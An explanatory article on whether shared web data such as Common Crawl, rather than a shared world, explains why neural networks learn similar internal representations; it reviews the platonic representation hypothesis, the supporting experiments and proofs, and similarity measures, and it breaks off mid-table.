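# Does shared web data explain why neural networks learn similar representations?

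## What is said to converge, and why the training data is in question

Artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and much other software, often organise the same inputs in similar ways, even when different teams build and train them separately. In several studies, the similarity grows as the networks become larger and more capable. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that this happens because capable networks are approaching one shared statistical model of the world, an idea they called the platonic representation hypothesis. The similarity might instead come from shared training data. Many of these networks learned from overlapping copies of the web, above all from a public archive named Common Crawl, and programs fitted to the same pages might well turn out alike regardless of what the world is like.

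### Networks and representations

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. The first layer receives numbers that represent an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results on. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a program compares the output with a target, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute.

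The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are the network's representation of that input. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that these numbers can be treated as an arrow in a high-dimensional space, and that two inputs have similar representations when their arrows point in similar directions. In a language model, the arrow for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

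Each network represents an input as a list of numbers, but the numbers at the same position in two networks' lists don't correspond, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. Suppose two language models both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "jellyfish". The models agree about those animals even if their lists have no number in common. They disagree if one places "cat" closer to "dog" than "wolf" is, and the other places "wolf" closer. Representational similarity is the extent of such agreement over a whole set of inputs. (Most papers call it "alignment", a word that also means making AI systems follow human intentions.) Convergence is the stronger claim that representational similarity rises as models grow larger or more capable. One high similarity score does not establish convergence, since two networks could be just as similar at every size.

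Both models could have learned to put "dog" near "wolf" from different texts, because dogs and wolves are close relatives with similar bodies and habits, and any large body of writing about animals will reflect that. But perhaps both models also trained on the same encyclopaedia article about dogs, which mentions wolves in its opening lines.

### Pretraining and Common Crawl

The second possibility is plausible because of how language models learn. In pretraining, their main stage of training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. Modern pretraining sets run to trillions of tokens, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a collection of openly licensed text, describes the public internet as the default source of text at that scale.

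Few groups can copy the web themselves. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit Common Crawl in 2007 to supply researchers who lack the means. It has gathered pages since 2008 and gives away the whole archive, which now exceeds ten petabytes. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages.

Model builders usually filter Common Crawl's web archive before they use it. In 2019, Google cleaned a single crawl to make a dataset called C4 and trained its T5 models on it. By Common Crawl's account, more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from the archive, and LLaMA, BLOOM, Pythia and Falcon each drew on a filtered version. The organisation also cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used such data. Baack (2024) concludes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative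 AI Training Data* that the archive has arguably become a "foundational building block" for language models.

In Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Common Crawl's main crawl engineer calls the idea that the crawl contains the entire web "absolutely not true" and says it covers a very small share of all known addresses. The crawl isn't a random sample either, because the crawler gives priority to sites near the core of the network of links. The same well-connected sites therefore presumably turn up in crawl after crawl, and two teams that have never shared data may have trained on much the same pages. The 64% is a share of models, though, so it doesn't show how many documents any two of them have in common after filtering.

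### Similar networks before 2024

The observation predates large language models and comes from image recognition. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To compare the networks internally, the researchers matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with its own across the test images. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so the networks shared a core of features, but each also had some that the others lacked. Because the design and the pictures were held fixed, the experiment can only show how much depends on the random starting weights.

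Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, did vary the training images. They cut trained networks in two and joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another, with a small trainable layer between them to translate, a method later called stitching. If the hybrid still classifies images well, the lower layers must produce features that the upper layers can use. The upper part always came from the same ImageNet network, which misclassifies 43% of the test images on its own. The lower part came from a second ImageNet network, a network trained on Places (a collection of scene photographs), or one trained on a mixture of the two datasets.

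| Layer at the seam | Lower layers from ImageNet | Lower layers from Places | Lower layers from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Second | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Third | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Fourth | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Fifth | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The table gives error rates. Near the input, where networks pick out edges and simple patterns, it hardly matters which photographs a network learned from. It matters much more at the fifth layer, where accuracy falls by 22 points with the Places network and by 7 with the second ImageNet network. Adding ImageNet pictures to the training set recovers most of the loss, as one would expect if either shared data or a shared task made deep layers alike. Lenc and Vedaldi regard the deeper layers as more specific to the task. The mixture presumably included ImageNet's categories as well as its pictures, so we can't tell from the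 table which explanation is right.

Five years later, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) found much the same division using a different measure in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two networks' tables of similarities between the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were similar to networks trained on CIFAR-100, another such set, in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks were far less similar to the trained ones, so the resemblance came from learning. The two datasets are not fully independent, however, since both are labelled portions of one larger collection of web images. The paper also contains an early finding of convergence itself, that networks' representations grew more alike as the networks were made wider, with more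 units in each layer.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) named the idea the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. In this scenario, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representation, and better networks have better versions of it. At the opposite extreme is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network is different inside. Their stitching experiments supported the Anna Karenina scenario. Networks trained on labelled images could use layers from networks first trained on the images alone, with an error penalty of at most 5%. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images also improved a network trained on only 10,000, although theory does not guarantee that a stronger network's features will help a weaker one.

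Bansal and colleagues report, in a single sentence, that two networks could still exchange layers when they had trained on disjoint sets of pictures. At least in this small setting, then, networks can become similar without sharing any training examples. However, both sets came from the same source, with the same ten kinds of object and the same photographic conventions, so the result does not rule out the shared source as an explanation.

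### The hypothesis and its three pressures

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gathered these findings in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and added experiments of their own. They argue that networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" (kinds of data, such as text or images) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning under the label *Position*, which is for papers that argue a view.

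"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" defines reality as the probabilities of events in the world, including which events tend to occur together. A photograph and a sentence are both partial records of such events. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the objects outside their cave only by the shadows on its wall. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models match because "they're both shadows of the same world".

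Huh and colleagues say their hypothesis goes beyond the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks share a representation. They also propose that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data. The pre-2024 experiments described above all bear on whether networks share a representation, but none tests whether it reflects that reality.

The argument for it starts from what training does. From the family of functions that a given design can compute, training looks for the function *f* with the lowest value of

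average loss of *f* over the dataset + penalty for complexity.

Each of the three proposed pressures works on a different part of this.

The first is the growing number of tasks, which acts through the loss. Every training example and every objective is a constraint, and the more constraints there are, the fewer representations can satisfy them all. Fewer representations would work for a model that has to handle translation, arithmetic and conversation than for one that only sorts film reviews. On this account, next-word prediction already amounts to a great many tasks.

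A network's capacity affects convergence by limiting which functions the network can represent. If a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to reach it and learn different approximations instead, while two large networks can both reach it even if their designs differ.

Large networks could also fit their data in many convoluted ways. One proposed explanation for why they would still converge is a bias towards simple solutions. Some of this bias comes from penalties that engineers add deliberately, and some seems to arise in deep networks without any. If the bias strengthens with size, as this explanation assumes, larger networks should end up in a smaller set of solutions.

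Huh and colleagues explicitly make data part of their argument. They write that training on enough data, for example "the entire internet and all offline scientific measurements", ought to lead to a very small set of solutions. As more models train on internet-scale data, they add, the set that satisfies all the constraints must become relatively small. The argument depends mainly on their preceding claim that a model that fits the dataset better also fits reality better, because more data gives a better picture of the process that generated it.

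That is reasonable if the dataset is a fair sample of reality. A filtered web crawl is a sample of what people chose to put online, narrowed by the crawler's priorities and then by a quality filter. A network that fits it well has to satisfy constraints from both the world and the crawl. Other large networks that fit the same crawl have to satisfy the same constraints, and would converge for that reason alone. The other two pressures do not help to distinguish convergence caused by the world from convergence caused by the crawl. The best representation that large networks can reach is best for a particular objective on particular data, and the paper illustrates the simplicity bias with the many possible ways to "fit the same data". Together, the three pressures make a decent case that networks under the same constraints will come to resemble each other, but they do not establish where the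 constraints come from.

The best evidence offered against the shared-data explanation comes from comparing language models with image models, whose training data differ in kind. Similarity between the two also rose with capability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that this trend holds for newer language models when the image captions are informative enough.

### The test on 78 vision models

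For image models alone, the paper's main evidence is a comparison of 78 networks. Huh and colleagues first measured each network's performance on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which cover natural, specialised and artificial images. They trained only a simple classifier on top of each network's representations, leaving the network itself unchanged. They counted a task as solved if a network reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the networks by performance and measured representational similarity within each group, using 1,000 photographs from Places-365 (a version of the scene collection that Lenc and Vedaldi used). For each photograph, they listed the ten others that each network placed closest to it and counted how many photographs two networks' lists shared.

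Networks that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. On a map of all the models, the strong ones formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

The mix of 78 networks complicates this. Seventeen are vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant, that trained on large photographic collections. One is an untrained network. The other 60 are smaller networks of an older type, and 56 of those trained on image sets from two earlier studies of learning from artificial pictures, many of them computer-generated. A network trained only on generated textures will probably do badly on VTAB, and it will probably also differ from other networks in which bedrooms and beaches it represents as similar. The strong networks will mostly be those trained on photographs. Capability therefore varies with training data across the 78, and to some extent with design. The strong networks may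 cluster tightly because they are capable or because they trained on similar photographs, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The trend also depends on which similarity score is used. Huh and colleagues report that they first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds a link between performance and similarity only with scores that count shared neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that once the scores are corrected for chance agreement, neighbour overlap still increases with model size, but the increase in CKA largely disappears.

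A later and larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result. It compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. It broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which groups certain images together, and measured how consistently each dimension reappears in the other models. Some dimensions reappear widely, with scores up to 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect recurrence. Untrained networks score near the bottom of the scale. The widely shared dimensions mostly correspond to recognisable kinds of thing, such as animals or food, while human raters could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones.

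Design, objective, training data, size and performance all failed to explain why some models are richer in shared dimensions than others. This fits poorly with the idea that capability drives convergence, although recurring dimensions and shared neighbours are different quantities and could behave differently. The result also doesn't rule out an effect of training data, because most of the collections behind these models, including ImageNet and LAION, consist of photographs that people put on the web. LAION's compilers found theirs through Common Crawl. Comparing such collections can't show what a model would learn without any of them, even if it shows that the choice among them matters little.

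### The world or the archive

In Quanta Magazine's account of the reasoning behind the hypothesis, stronger models trained on the same data may be more alike simply because they are better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Similarity between models trained on different data is more persuasive evidence, and similarity between models trained on different kinds of data is more persuasive still. However, different data is hard to find because so many datasets come from the same web crawl.

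Researchers studying the same phenomenon in language models now draw opposite conclusions from it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics rather than to a common model of reality. Its main support is that randomly initialised networks were even more similar than trained ones, which is good evidence about architecture but not about data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also leans towards training-data statistics as the explanation for most of the models it covers, but leaves the question open because it lacks the data to decide.

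The influence of shared web data is hard to separate from that of the world, partly because web pages describe the world. Pages mention dogs and wolves together because the animals are related, so a model trained on those pages also learns some zoology. "Shared web data" can also mean several things, from literal copies of a page to common ways of describing a dog, and similar network designs could produce agreement on their own. Asking whether two models agree because of the world or because of shared data therefore means asking whether they would still put "dog" near "wolf" if they had no pages in common, a case that seldom occurs by itself.

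## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

Two models trained on no pages in common could still both place "dog" near "wolf" for more than one reason. It helps to state the possible causes and work out where their predictions differ before treating a measured similarity as evidence for any of them.

### Four explanations

According to the shared-documents explanation, two models are similar because they trained on the same pages or near-copies of them. If so, they should also share any mistakes in those pages.

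According to the shared-description explanation, models learn similar representations because people describe and photograph things in similar ways. Writers often compare dogs with wolves but seldom with jackals, which are also close relatives, and photographers tend to put the dog in the middle of the frame. Models would learn the same patterns even if their training sets had no pages in common.

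According to the shared-world explanation, networks learn similar representations because different kinds of data reflect the structure of the same world. Dogs and wolves have similar skulls and similar genomes, so they would be close together in both X-ray and DNA data even if nobody had ever compared them in writing. The platonic representation hypothesis can be true only if this explanation is at least partly right.

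The shared-design explanation is that networks built and trained in similar ways may organise inputs alike whatever data they train on. Nearly all current language models are transformers (a design in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions), and nearly all learn by predicting the next token. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the untrained language models scored 0.864 on CKA, against 0.612 for the trained ones. The untrained models had learned from no data, so their high score can only come from the design, the test inputs and the way CKA works.

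All four explanations can be true of the same pair of models. The world affects the descriptions that people write in documents, so two models trained on the same page about animals are exposed to the same facts and the same writer's habits. Each network's design then affects which of these regularities it picks up. The useful question is therefore how much similarity would remain if one of the causes were absent.

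### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the similarity of two models when one thing about them changes, if a single explanation accounts for all of that similarity.

| Explanation | No shared documents | Different languages | Different types of data | Different architecture or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Large drop | Large drop, unless the pages are translations | Large drop, unless images and texts come from the same pages | Little change |
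| Shared description | Little change if the writers have the same habits | Drop, as far as habits differ | Partial drop, since people photograph many of the things they write about | Little change |
| Shared world | Little change | Little change for things that both languages describe | Similarity remains for whatever both types record | Little change if both networks are capable enough |
| Shared design | Little change | Little change | Little change if the design stays the same | Large drop |

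Few single results can decide between the explanations. If models remain similar after shared documents are removed from their training data, shared documents were not the main cause, but the other three explanations all predict that result. Changing the type of data is a stricter test, but image models and language models usually also differ in design, so a drop in similarity could come from either difference. The shared-description and shared-world explanations are the hardest to separate because people selected or wrote nearly all the training data.

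*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) trained networks to predict how a scene changes from one moment to the next, starting each from a different pretrained image network. Those that started from vision transformers became more similar during training, while the one that started from a ResNet, an older type of network, diverged from them. All had the same objective, so the result suggests that architecture limits how similar a shared task can make networks. However, the pretrained networks probably also differed in their original training images, so architecture may not be the only cause of the divergence.

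The table also assumes that the test inputs stay the same. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that a set of representations depends on both the network and the inputs, so changing the inputs alone can change the similarity.

### From co-occurrence to a shared representation

Huh and colleagues support the shared-world explanation with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. They offer its result as one candidate for what networks converge on.

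In the argument, the world is a sequence of separate events. An observation turns each event into something a sensor or a person can record, such as a patch of pixels or a word. Observation is one-to-one, meaning that an event always produces the same record and different events produce different records.

Let P(a) be the probability of event *a*, and P(a,b) the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together in time. Now train a contrastive learner, a network that has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn independently at random. Suppose a share *q* of its training pairs are of the first kind. Then the pair (a,b) turns up as a genuine pair with probability *q* P(a,b), and as a random pair with probability (1 − *q*) P(a) P(b). The best possible learner reports the logarithm of the ratio between these:

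log [*q* P(a,b) / ((1 − *q*) P(a) P(b))] = log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The other term, *c*, is the same for every pair.

The learner has to express its answer as a dot product, which means multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the results. Writing *f*(a) for the representation of *a*, a perfectly trained learner therefore satisfies

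*f*(a) · *f*(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + *c*.

The full set of dot products determines the representation, except for a rotation or reflection of all the vectors together, which doesn't affect which items are close to each other.

The last step brings in another type of data. One-to-one observation preserves probabilities, so if an event makes up 20% of what happens, its pixel patch makes up 20% of the images and its word makes up 20% of the text. The same holds for pairs of events. A learner trained on images and a learner trained on text therefore fit the same mutual information, and their dot products are equal apart from the constants, even if neither has seen the other's data.

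The argument has a technical gap, because not every table of numbers can arise from dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists under a condition they call "somewhat strict". Different events must occur together no more often than chance and at similar rates, and each event must occur near itself far more often than that. Dogs and wolves violate this condition because they appear together more often than chance. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect it can be relaxed, since networks can converge without an exact fit.

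### A worked example

Suppose "banana" appears in 20% of the short passages in a text collection, "yellow" in 25%, and both in 10%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of passages. They appear together twice as often, so their pointwise mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Corpus | P(banana) | P(yellow) | P(both) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
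| Original | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Separate: no passage in common, same rates | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Terse: writers omit the obvious | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | ln 1 = 0 |

Ideal learners trained on the original corpus and the separate one would reach the same dot product for this pair, even though the two corpora share no passages. The terse corpus comes from the same world, where bananas are just as yellow, but its writers leave this out because they assume readers know it. Two learners that fit the terse corpus exactly will agree perfectly with each other, but both will wrongly represent "banana" and "yellow" as unrelated.

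So the argument depends on shared statistics. A shared world produces them only if people report events at the rates at which they happen. Shared documents produce them no matter how distorted the documents are, and so do shared habits of description.

The terse corpus is an extreme case of reporting bias, the tendency of texts to rarely state common facts and to concentrate on what is unusual. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) describe this bias in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, taking the term from Gordon and Van Durme. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that texts give for objects with the colours that language models predict for them. The models did worst on the objects with the most reporting bias, and training on images as well as text reduced the problem but did not remove it.

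Scale also seems to help. Liu and colleagues asked larger text-only models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some of this local reporting bias. Such models evidently don't depend only on how often "banana" appears beside "yellow".

### Where the assumptions fail

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observation is not one-to-one, since a photograph and its caption contain different information. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, prove that this difference limits how closely image and text representations can match. If texts never mention the colour of objects, no text model can match the part of an image model's representation that encodes colour, however it is trained.

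Language models also have a different objective from the learner in the argument, because they predict the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) extends the argument to joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, and examines what changes for language models. A JEPA learns to give similar representations to two inputs that belong together, under a constraint that stops it from giving every input the same representation. Under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on different types of data learn the same representation up to rotation if their training pairs connect the same states of the world with the same probabilities. If the probabilities differ, the theory puts an upper limit on the mismatch between the representations. In 300 small artificial worlds, the mismatch never exceeded 18% of that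 limit.

Next-token prediction fits this scheme poorly. It pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share the author's wording and style as well as the subject. A network can use part of its representation for the wording, which no image contains. Even with perfect training, next-token prediction determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching can change which items are neighbours.

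Balestriero and LeCun tested this on 29,000 photographs with five captions each. They trained one text network on pairs of captions of the same photograph, another on pairs of fragments of the same caption, and a third on next-token prediction. They then compared each with a separately trained image network using the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the number of shared neighbours, counted as in the test on 78 vision models, divided by ten. The scores were 0.062 for pairs of captions, 0.047 for pairs of fragments and 0.042 for next-token prediction, with 0.010 expected by chance. The three text networks were the same size and trained on the same captions, so the training method accounts for the differences.

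They found a similar effect among image networks. DINOv2, a widely used image model, learned from pairs of crops, each pair taken from the same photograph. It was more similar to a new network trained on crops from the same video frame (similarity 0.144) than to one trained on different frames from the same clip (0.132). Matching the training method raised the similarity, as the shared-design explanation predicts.

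Networks trained on a shared world can also fail to develop similar representations when each learns from only one aspect of it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and trained transformers on seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained only city labels and answers, not the coordinates. Networks trained on different single tasks represented the same cities quite differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task produced a surface, and the compass-direction task produced scattered clusters. Representations also varied considerably between networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights.

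When Park trained networks on two or three tasks each, their representations became much more similar, even if the networks had no task in common. Their CKA levelled off at around 0.85 in the later layers. All the networks had the same architecture, so design alone can't explain why more tasks made them more alike. The result supports the part of the hypothesis that attributes convergence to the number of tasks. But every answer in Park's setup follows exactly from the coordinates, so the experiment has no equivalent of writers leaving out what is obvious.

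### Colour in images, text and human perception

Huh and colleagues also checked the mutual-information argument on real data, using colour. For images, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours from the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other. They turned the counts into mutual information and treated a low value as a large distance. Then they looked for the three-dimensional arrangement of colours that best fitted these distances.

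For the text side, they put 20 colour words into short, plain sentences and took the representations from two language models, RoBERTa and SimCSE. RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words, and SimCSE is a contrastive model built on RoBERTa. They arranged the words in three dimensions by the same method. They used CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances match differences that look equal to the eye, as a reference for human perception.

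The pixel counts and both language models gave roughly the same layout as CIELAB. The pixel counts involve no neural network, so a common network design can't explain why they match the language models. They also contain no text, so shared documents are an unlikely cause.

The result gives only limited support to the shared-world explanation. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, where shades change gradually, so almost any set of photographs would place similar colours together. The text comes from people, who use colour words according to how colours look to them, so the language models may have learned the layout of human perception from those descriptions. Huh and colleagues also rotated, scaled and if necessary flipped each layout to fit CIELAB as closely as possible, then judged the match by eye. The study illustrates how co-occurrence can produce the same structure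 in two types of data, but it doesn't measure how closely the two layouts agree.

### Geometry derived from word counts

Two studies from 2026 go further and use co-occurrence to predict the shape of a representation before looking at any model. Both start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. These vectors closely follow the strongest patterns in a table of mutual information between words.

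*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models arrange the months in a circle. In English Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March co-occur about as much as June and August do. Mathematically, the main patterns in any table with this property are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. By similar reasoning, historical years should form an open, rippled curve, and US states something like a map.

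Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in word vectors computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Word2vec is a shallow method and Gemma is a deep transformer, so the shapes don't seem to depend on a particular architecture.

Some irregularities show where the geometry comes from. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because people chose to write so many Wikipedia articles about them. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than it should, which is an effect of the model's design.

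The researchers then set every count in the table of months, including each month's count with itself, to the value expected by chance, so that any two months looked unrelated. The circle survived, with the months in the right order, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

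The circle survives because the vectors are compressed. With 25,000 words and only 1,000 numbers per word, the vectors can't reproduce every entry in the table, so they keep the strongest patterns. The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, and the change affected only the 144 entries pairing months with months. If the vectors had as many numbers as there are words, they could reproduce the altered entries exactly and the circle would disappear.

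The worked example therefore understates what real models can learn. A compressed representation could still connect bananas with yellow through words like "ripe" and "lemon", which may partly explain why large models overcome some reporting bias. It also follows that how a model represents the year doesn't depend on any particular set of sentences about months. This counts against a narrow version of the shared-documents explanation, in which similarity comes from a few memorised passages. It doesn't test the broader version, because the researchers edited the table of counts, not the documents. Removing whole documents would also have removed the seasonal words.

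*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same approach to categories. Nava and Wyart measured how far apart words are in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, and found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with this distance. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". From this they proved that the main directions in the word vectors should separate broad categories before narrow ones, so animals split from plants before birds split from fish.

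The researchers tested the prediction on many small branches of WordNet, sampling up to 5,000 for each starting word. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the prediction far better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. The same theoretical model approximately reproduces a pattern of right angles between general and specific concepts, which earlier researchers had explained by its usefulness to the language model. The test excluded words with several meanings among the candidates, and the proofs cover word2vec but not transformers.

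If the geometry follows from counts, two models will share it whenever their training texts have similar counts. The studies don't establish why the counts are similar. The texts may describe the same facts about the world, such as seasons and biological kinship, but the models may also have trained on some of the same text. Wikipedia's counts partly reflect its editors' interests, and Gemma presumably trained on Wikipedia or copies of it.

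### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, reach a stronger conclusion using a different approach. They prove that two networks "trained on different data" can learn exactly the same representation, up to rotation and an overall scale. The result's relevance here depends heavily on what the theorem counts as different data.

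The networks in the proof are linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix:

output = *M*ₒ *W*_D ⋯ *W*₂ *W*₁ *M*ᵢ *x*.

Training adjusts the matrices *W*. The outer matrices *M* stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network. Two networks, A and B, may differ in their outer matrices and number of layers. A receives *Z*_A *x* and B receives *Z*_B *x*, where each *Z* is an invertible matrix that recodes the same underlying data *x*. Both are trained to predict the same labels, which are a linear function of *x* plus random noise.

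Low error alone would not make A and B similar. Training to the lowest error fixes the product of the *W* matrices but not the individual matrices. Multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse changes the representation between them but leaves the output the same. Infinitely many solutions therefore have the same error, and almost none of them match between two networks.

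The choice among them comes from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in steps based on a few examples at a time. Its steps have an approximate side effect. The method behaves as if it minimised

error + step size × average squared gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly each example pulls on the weights. Among solutions with the same error, training therefore prefers the one with the smallest gradients. Making the gradients smaller in one layer makes them larger in the next, and only one balance between the two gives the smallest total. When Ziyin and Chuang solve for that balance, the recoding matrices and the fixed outer matrices cancel out. What remains depends only on the underlying data and the labels, so every trained layer of A matches every trained layer of B.

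"Different data" in the theorem therefore means the same items with the same labels, in two reversible codes. This is a fair idealisation of one world seen through two sensors, but the content overlaps completely, so we can't use the theorem to predict what happens when models learn from separate collections of web pages.

The match comes from a side effect of the training method, which both networks share. The platonic representation hypothesis proposes a different cause, which doesn't apply here because all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is more capable or handles more tasks than the others. The proof shows how shared design, such as a training method, can turn equivalent data into identical representations.

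Ziyin and Chuang list several conditions that break the perfect match. One is weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training. Huh and colleagues had named it as a possible source of the simplicity bias that should make networks' representations more alike. In these linear networks, however, it makes the middle layers depend on how each network's inputs are coded. The match also fails if training stops at a poor solution, or if the matching solution is too steep for the step size to reach. With infinitely small steps, the side effect disappears and the result depends on the random starting weights.

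Changing the labels also breaks the match, although changing how the inputs are coded does not. Ziyin and Chuang describe this as a prediction that no experiment had yet confirmed. If it holds for language models, it matters for comparisons across languages, because an English model and a French one predict different words.

The match can also fail if each network's inputs contain features that the other's lack and the labels depend on those features. Most pairs of real training sets probably differ in this way, since even two filtered versions of the same web archive each contain some pages that the other lacks.

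## Measuring similarity without being misled

Researchers test the four explanations' predictions by comparing similarity scores, but these scores can differ for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. For example, CKA can be higher for larger tables of numbers, even when the numbers are random and unrelated. Suppose two small language models trained on separate texts have a CKA of 0.5, and two large ones have a CKA of 0.8. If unrelated random tables as large as the models' representations produce the same two scores, the increase is not evidence that the models converged without shared documents.

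### Five ways to compare two networks

To compare models A and B, a researcher first runs the same *n* test items, such as photographs or sentences, through both and records one vector per item from each model. When A takes captions and B takes pictures, each item is a picture with its caption.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only each item's closest companions. Let *N*_A(i) be the *k* items that A places closest to item *i*, and *N*_B(i) the *k* items that B places closest to it. The score is

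average over all *i* of |*N*_A(i) ∩ *N*_B(i)| / *k*,

where the bars count the items on both lists. If A's three nearest neighbours for an item are {2, 5, 7} and B's are {2, 7, 9}, the lists share items 2 and 7, so this item scores 2/3.

Unrelated models also share a few neighbours by chance. Each item on A's list has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being on B's list, so this is the expected chance score. For *k* = 10 and 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The meaning of a score therefore depends on both the number of items and *k*. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score trivially approaches 1 as *k* approaches the size of the whole set.

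CKA compares all pairs of items. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector from every item's vector and then takes the dot product of every pair. This gives two tables, *K* for A and *L* for B, and

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all entries. Large entries count most, so a few items far from the average can dominate the result.

RSA starts from distances instead of dot products. With 1,024 items there are 523,776 pairs, and each model gives a distance for every one. In the common rank-based version,

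RSA = correlation between the ranks of A's distances and the ranks of B's distances.

Procrustes fitting, named after the innkeeper in Greek myth who made his guests fit the bed, rotates one model's whole set of vectors until it lies as close as possible to the other's. With *X* and *Y* as the two centred tables of vectors and *Q* as any rotation or reflection,

Procrustes similarity = 1 − (smallest possible ‖*X* − *YQ*‖) / ‖*Y*‖,

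where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Model stitching, the method that Lenc and Vedaldi used on image networks, measures whether one network can work with the other's representation:

stitching penalty = error of (upper layers of B after translating layer after lower layers of A) − error of B alone.

Of the five methods, only stitching feeds one network's output into another, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* describes it as a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable in use.

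| Method | Differences that don't affect the result | Result for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Any that leave each item's *k* closest items the same | *k*/(*n* − 1) |
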